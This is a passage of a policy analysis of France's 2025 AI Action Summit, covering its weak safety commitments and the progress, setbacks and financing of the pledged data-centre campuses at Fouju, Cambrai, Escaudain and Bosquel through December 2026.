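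Müller and Spielkamp refused to join the coalition, which they called "window-dressing", because its founding document contains no enforceable obligations. That criticism was fair, but an observatory can be useful without binding anyone, since companies publish little about the energy their models use. Jessica Galissaire of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique, who was otherwise scathing about the summit, told Davies that she looked forward to the observatory's results. Neither the coalition nor the observatory deals with the safety of models.

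The AI Action Summit's declaration, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), does mention safety, though it applies only to civil uses of AI. HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* lists the declaration's priorities. Safety is one of seven qualities named in the priority that AI be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". The other priorities include innovation without market concentration, good effects on work, sustainability and international coordination.

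The Paris text sets no limits on dangerous capabilities and requires no tests. Galissaire said that on fundamental rights the signatories had "just committed to talking more". By comparison, Cafétech counted 18 mentions of risks in the Bletchley declaration. Chappaz made the Paris text sound much firmer than it is when she told the deputies that it aimed to govern the use of algorithms in sensitive areas.

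Fifty-eight countries signed the summit's declaration on 11 February, along with the European Union and the African Union Commission, and HRD later counted 64 signatories. The United States and Britain did not sign. Britain said the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions of national security. The United States gave no immediate reason, but Vice-President JD Vance attacked excessive regulation in his speech.

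American pressure may also explain part of the text's weakness. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a Times report that Washington had stipulated no mention of existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations in the statement. The declaration does make sustainability a priority, so the organisers did not give way on everything. It does not mention existential risk, but Bouverot had left loss of control off the agenda anyway.

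### How the summit used the safety report

The French organisers did address some risks. A French government list of results on trusted AI includes a ranking of how secure AI systems are and a tool that detects deepfakes in under three seconds. Africanews' *Paris AI summit* (2025) reported support for a shared collection of software against hate speech and child sexual abuse. In *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Singh and Verdier write that the working group they chaired, of 29 states together with companies, international bodies and civil society groups, spent seven months mapping AI governance, including safety frameworks. ITU's *AI Action Summit report* summed up the approach as "tools not rules". Such tools help against existing harms but are of little use for judging what more capable models might do.

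That was the subject of the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit. Bengio led the work, which 30 countries backed, and the report came out in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. The press kit gave it a respectable place, describing Bletchley as the start of a scientific consensus to which Paris would add technical solutions and common standards. But Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that discussion of the report took place in "a back room", and the ITU account found it "somewhat out of kilter" with the summit's more pragmatic approach.

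The press kit had also promised that the summit would take stock of AI companies' voluntary safety commitments. Presentations of the companies' safety frameworks took place that week, but according to Ó hÉigeartaigh the participating organisations had to arrange them hastily themselves, in hotels around Paris.

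## What became of the pledges by December 2026

The three largest pledges behind the €109 billion, together worth up to €80 billion, came from the UAE, Brookfield and Fluidstack. In December 2026, almost two years after the summit, none of the large campuses planned under them was open. Fluidstack, the only one of the three that had promised to have a campus running in 2026, had pulled out by then.

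A developer first needs a site and an agreement with RTE, the grid operator, on how much power it will get and when. It then needs permits, which for a campus of this size involve an environmental study and a public inquiry. It also has to raise money for both the buildings and the chips. It can build only after these steps, and it usually opens a few buildings at a time. The table gives the furthest stage each main project is known to have reached. SoftBank and Nebius were not among the investors known in February 2025.

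| Project | Planned capacity | Furthest known stage | Latest information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campus IA, Fouju (UAE and partners) | 1.4 GW | Grid contract and first permits; works scheduled from September 2026 | October 2026 |
| Campus IA, second site | Would help bring the venture to 3 GW | No site chosen | June 2026 |
| Brookfield, Cambrai | Up to 1 GW | Site chosen, still "planned" | June 2026 |
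| Brookfield, Escaudain | 700 MW | Site chosen, developer committed | June 2026 |
| Fluidstack, Bosquel | 1 GW | Abandoned in March 2026 | May 2026 |
| SoftBank, northern France | 3.1 GW in the first phase | Selected as developer at Bosquel | May 2026 |
| Nebius, Béthune | Not known | Opening planned for the end of 2026 | October 2026 |

### The Emirati campus at Fouju

The Emirati pledge led to a joint venture in May 2025. MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral and the American chipmaker Nvidia founded it at the Choose France conference to build Europe's largest AI campus near Paris, according to École polytechnique's *MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral AI, and NVIDIA Launch Joint Venture* (2025). The venture, Campus IA, considered 55 sites in France. It chose 70 hectares of farmland at Fouju, a village of about 650 people south-east of Paris, partly because 400-kilovolt power lines already cross the area.

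The whole campus would cost €30 to €50 billion, the same range the Élysée had given in February. But the first phase has a budget of only €8 billion, according to *Bilan de la concertation* (Durand and Gillard, 2025), the report by the overseers of the project's public consultation. That covers three of about a dozen data centres, their computer equipment, a training building and a temporary substation. The other buildings would follow from 2029, for operators that would rent or buy the space. So 73% to 84% of the Emirati pledge depends on a second phase for which the venture still has to find customers.

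The consultation, which the law did not require, ran from 13 October to 23 November 2025. Turnout was modest, with 135 people at the opening meeting and 85 at the last. An earlier inquiry into rezoning the land stopped when a wildlife survey found the corn bunting, a protected bird, and the venture had to redraw the project's boundary. Residents asked for studies of noise, water use and health effects, and some wanted a national moratorium on data centres. Durand and Gillard recommended a more accurate name than "campus", such as "network of data centres".

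On 26 January 2026, Campus IA signed a grid contract for 240 megawatts by the end of 2027 and 700 before the end of 2029, with room to reach 1,400 later. According to RTE (2026), this was the first use of the fast-track procedure announced at the summit. The schedule was slightly later than the one in the consultation documents, which gave 2028 for the 700-megawatt connection. First power is due less than two years after the contract. That is much faster than the five years for new lines that Fatih Birol had warned of in Paris, because a site under existing lines avoids most of that wait.

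Campus IA received its environmental authorisations on 29 July and its first-phase building permit on 28 August, according to *Calendrier du projet Campus IA* (2026), a timeline from Brie des Rivières et Châteaux, the group of local councils that includes Fouju. The timeline puts the start of works in September and delivery in early 2028. The scheduled start does not prove that construction began, and archaeologists were due to keep digging on 15 hectares until the end of the year. But the project has a contractor, the French construction group Eiffage, according to Switchgear Magazine. It also has a customer in Mistral, which reserved up to 200 megawatts on 1 June.

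The Groupe d'études géopolitiques had used a price of about €40 billion per gigawatt of AI computing. At that price, the €8 billion for the first phase would pay for 200 megawatts, about as much as Mistral's reservation. The first phase looks like a real project of that size, with an option on something much larger.

In June 2026 the partners raised their goal for Campus AI to as much as 3 GW across France and described the choice of a second site as "imminent", according to Gulf Today's *MGX, Mistral and Bpifrance scale Campus AI to 3GW across France* (2026). They said the expansion would double the initial investment. No second site is known to have been chosen by December.

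### Brookfield stays and Fluidstack leaves

Brookfield also raised its pledge from €20 billion to €30 billion at Choose France in June 2026, according to Baxtel, a data-centre directory. Data4, which Brookfield owns, is to build and run the campuses at Cambrai and Escaudain.

Cambrai was the centrepiece in February 2025, but it seems to be behind schedule. DC Byte, a market research firm, expected construction to begin by early 2026 and the first phase to open around the end of 2027. In June 2026, Data Center Map's *DATA4 Cambrai* still listed the site as planned. Such directories can be out of date, so this is only weak evidence of a delay.

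The project at Escaudain, a former steelworks site near Valenciennes, has progressed faster. According to Baxtel's *Data4 Chosen for €5bn Data Center Project in Northern France*, the local authority chose Data4 and a construction firm at the end of 2025, subject to a feasibility study, and the data centre campus could open by 2030 if it went ahead. Data4 (2026) confirmed the project and its €5 billion cost on 12 June 2026. Telecompaper's *Data4 confirms EUR 5 bln data centre project in Hauts-de-France* gives the capacity as 700 megawatts across four data centres.

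Data4's figure works out to about €7 billion per gigawatt, less than a fifth of the think tank's figure. It probably leaves out the chips, which tenants usually supply. An investor that counts the chips can therefore announce several times as much money for the same capacity, so the amounts in euros are a poor guide to how much computing France will get.

Fluidstack missed its 2026 date. In March 2026, Bloomberg reported that the company had abandoned its one-gigawatt site at Bosquel, near Amiens, and a second project south of Paris tied to Mistral. The Energy Mag's *Fluidstack Abandons $11B France AI Data Center Projects, Pivoting to US expansion* (2026) attributed the decision to larger contracts in the United States. The decision hurt Macron's argument as well as his total, because Fluidstack had praised French electricity in February 2025 and then followed customers to the United States.

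The local authorities reopened the site to other bidders and found one within about ten weeks. On 30 May, SoftBank Group (2026) announced that its joint venture with Sesterce, a French cloud company, would develop a 1 GW campus at Bosquel. The government's work on sites and grid connections was still useful after the investor left, but the new campus will not be ready in 2026 either.

The project closest to opening is at Béthune, near Lille, where the Dutch cloud company Nebius planned to start by the end of 2026. Mestayer (2026), in *Nebius lève encore 250 millions d'euros pour son data center*, puts the full investment at €8 billion. In late October Nebius was still raising part of the money.

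### What the government meant by "secured"

On 30 January 2026, Anne Le Hénanff, the minister for AI and digital affairs, gathered data-centre developers at the finance ministry. The ministry's press release, *Rencontres des Centres de données* (2026), reported 63 suitable sites, up from 35 a year earlier, and said developers had secured 26 of them. Five sites could each draw more than 700 megawatts within three to four years: Fouju, Bosquel, Escaudain, Dunkirk and Montereau.

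Developers were looking for 28.6 GW in total. The ministry counted 5.8 GW of this as "secured", meaning that the developer had a site and commitments for a grid connection. A project could qualify without permits or financing. Fouju's developer had signed its grid contract four days earlier and would not have a building permit for another seven months.

France's export surplus averaged 10.5 GW in 2025. At full power, the secured projects would draw 5.8 GW, or 55% of that surplus, while the 28.6 GW developers were asking for would be 2.7 times the surplus. But data centres draw less than their connections allow. The regional environmental authority expected Fouju to use about 0.85 GW of its 1.4 GW. If every project used the same share, the secured projects would take a third of the surplus, but everything developers were asking for would take about 17 GW, still more than the surplus.

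Either amount would be a huge change. All the large data centres in France together used an average of about half a gigawatt of electricity in 2024, according to *La consommation d'électricité des data centers en 2024* (2026) by SDES, the government's environmental statistics office.

According to a more flattering figure, attributed to the newspaper La Tribune, nearly €90 billion of the €109 billion had been secured. The ministry's release states that more than 75% of the 13 developers that had made announcements at the summit, at Choose France or at its newer French edition had secured a site or were in the process of doing so, but it gives no amount in euros. Since €90 billion is 83% of €109 billion, the newspaper's figure probably used the same criterion, counting the full value of pledges whose developers had a site or expected one soon.

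If so, the €90 billion must have included a good deal of money that nobody had committed. With the UAE counted at €50 billion, all the other pledges came to €59 billion, so reaching €90 billion would take at least €31 billion from Fouju, where the first phase has a budget of €8 billion. The count may well have also included Fluidstack, which left seven weeks later.

### Choose France 2026

The government used the same method on 1 June 2026, when Macron's Choose France conference produced 71 announcements worth €93 billion, about twice the total for all the conferences from 2018 to 2024. Most of the money seems to have been for data centres.

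The largest pledge came from SoftBank, the Japanese investor and Stargate partner. SoftBank Group (2026) pledged up to €75 billion for 5 GW of data centres in France, starting with €45 billion for 3.1 GW in the north. The first sites named were Dunkirk, Bosquel and Bouchain (Fortune, 2026). SoftBank described only the first phase as part of the conference, so its share of the €93 billion is probably €45 billion, or 48%. The UAE may have had about the same share of the €109 billion.

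The two totals overlap, so adding them together would count some investment twice. Bosquel was in the first through Fluidstack and is in the second through SoftBank. Brookfield's €30 billion includes the €20 billion it had already pledged for the summit. However, SoftBank's pledge is for named sites, and it had already been chosen as developer for one of them, whereas the UAE had no site when the Élysée announced its investment.

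### Delays, neighbours and jobs

Developers and local opponents both complain about the procedures, for opposite reasons. The fast track had evidently not solved the problem for everyone by May, when a government-commissioned working group, the Groupe de travail numérique (2026), proposed that RTE keep a shared reserve of high-voltage cable to limit connection delays, and that the state publish average waiting times for permits and grid connections. The group also suggested filtering lawsuits, shortening the time for appeals or removing one level of court.

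Lawsuits are now the main threat to the timetable at Fouju. Environmental groups began legal action in August over the site's backup generators, leaks of long-lasting pollutants from its cooling fluids and the heat it would release, according to Compare the Cloud's *French NGOs move to block €30bn data centre*. There were five challenges by 9 October. Blot's *Réduire l'empreinte environnementale et climatique d'un méga centre de données* gives the latest count, six by 23 October. In France a challenge does not normally stop work unless a judge suspends the permit, but it can make lenders wait. In Atlantico's *Quand les recours paralysent l'avenir* (2026), a columnist accused the groups of fighting progress, wealth and jobs.

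The village is split over the campus. Fouju's mayor, Jonathan Wochenmayer, told AFP that it should bring in millions of euros a year, compared with the village's current annual budget of €650,000. He wants to renovate the school and lay new pavements. He also said the site is 2.8 km from the village and would bring less traffic than the other projects proposed for it. The same report, Terra Daily's *France's data centre ambitions bump up against rural fears*, quotes Jean-François Dupont, who heads the local environmental group FNE 77. He accepts that France needs data centres, "but not monsters like this one", and worries most about pollution from testing 613 backup generators. About 100 people held a protest picnic in May.

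Jobs are a weak argument for these campuses. Campus IA's backers expect 300 to 500 direct jobs at Fouju, and the consultation documents add more than 1,000 indirect ones. Even with 500 direct jobs, the investment comes to €60 to €100 million per job. Data4 promises 2,400 permanent jobs in the region from its Escaudain campus, which is half the size, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Data4*. The gap is too wide for the two companies to be counting the same thing, and Data4's figure very likely includes jobs at suppliers and other local firms. Data centres employ many people during construction but few afterwards, so local tax revenue is a better reason for a village to want one.

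### Whose computing power?

Ministers more often defend the data centres on grounds of sovereignty, meaning France's ability to run its digital services without depending on foreign powers. "Digital sovereignty will be my guiding principle," Le Hénanff told La Tribune (quoted in Lahaye, 2026, *Follow the money*). Campus IA made the same case at the consultation, claiming that more than 80% of French data sits in the United States and that Fouju would help bring it back under French and European control.

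In January 2026, Arnaud Saint-Martin, an LFI deputy whose constituency is near Fouju, told the government that the campus would deepen France's dependence, because most of the money is foreign, Nvidia supplies the critical technology and the American tech giants could rent the space. The education minister, Édouard Geffray, read out a reply on behalf of a colleague. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Centre de données à Fouju*, he said that hosting data in France affected how European law applied, and that the country had plentiful low-carbon electricity. He did not address Nvidia or the Emirati fund. Saint-Martin complained that the answer was unsatisfying.

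Geffray had a point, since a French site is subject to French courts and inspectors and depends on the French grid. But its location doesn't determine who owns the building, who makes the chips or who can use them. Durand and Gillard, who took no side on the project, asked the state to clarify what it meant by digital sovereignty and asked Campus IA how it would protect data from foreign laws.

The Observatoire des multinationales' *Behind the data center boom in France* (2026) goes further than Saint-Martin. It argues that the policy mainly benefits large American technology and finance companies, while French builders and electrical firms get a small share and France takes a subordinate place in the industry. The evidence for this is stronger for some projects than others. Google and Microsoft are planning their own sites in France, which fits the argument. At Fouju, though, Mistral has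 reserved up to 200 of the first 240 megawatts, so a French company could be using most of the capacity when the campus opens. Mistral's share would fall to 14% if the site reached full size. Thibaud Desfossés, the president of Campus IA, accepted that such projects should be judged by what they bring to France when he said in June that "every gigawatt should compound value in France, not simply flow through it".

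Macron has since moved towards the critics on this point. On 15 November 2026 he called for a common European strategy on data centres, with part of the computing capacity reserved for European companies, which implies that foreign-owned data centres on French soil are not enough for sovereignty. He set a goal of one gigawatt by the end of 2028, at a cost of about €50 billion over five years, and said it would allow Mistral to "stay in the competition" (Njeh, 2026, *IA : Macron veut doter l'Europe d'un gigawatt de capacité de calcul*).

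The size and price match the top of the Emirati offer of February 2025, but this time Macron was asking for the money rather than announcing it. The date is also ambitious. Fouju's grid contract guarantees only 240 megawatts by the end of 2027 and does not require an increase to 700 megawatts until late 2029, so most of the gigawatt would have to come from other sites.

On 2 December, Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, brought together eight companies at the Élysée: Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens. Mistral and ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, agreed to work on European computing capacity for advanced AI models. The Élysée estimated that the industrial projects could add as much as €150 billion a year to Europe's GDP by 2030–2035. *Intelligence artificielle : Macron réunit huit géants européens* (Yehaiten, 2026) also reports that some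 80 European companies presented about 30 projects worth just over €3 billion. Even if all of that went into data centres, it would cover about 6% of the €50 billion Macron had asked for.
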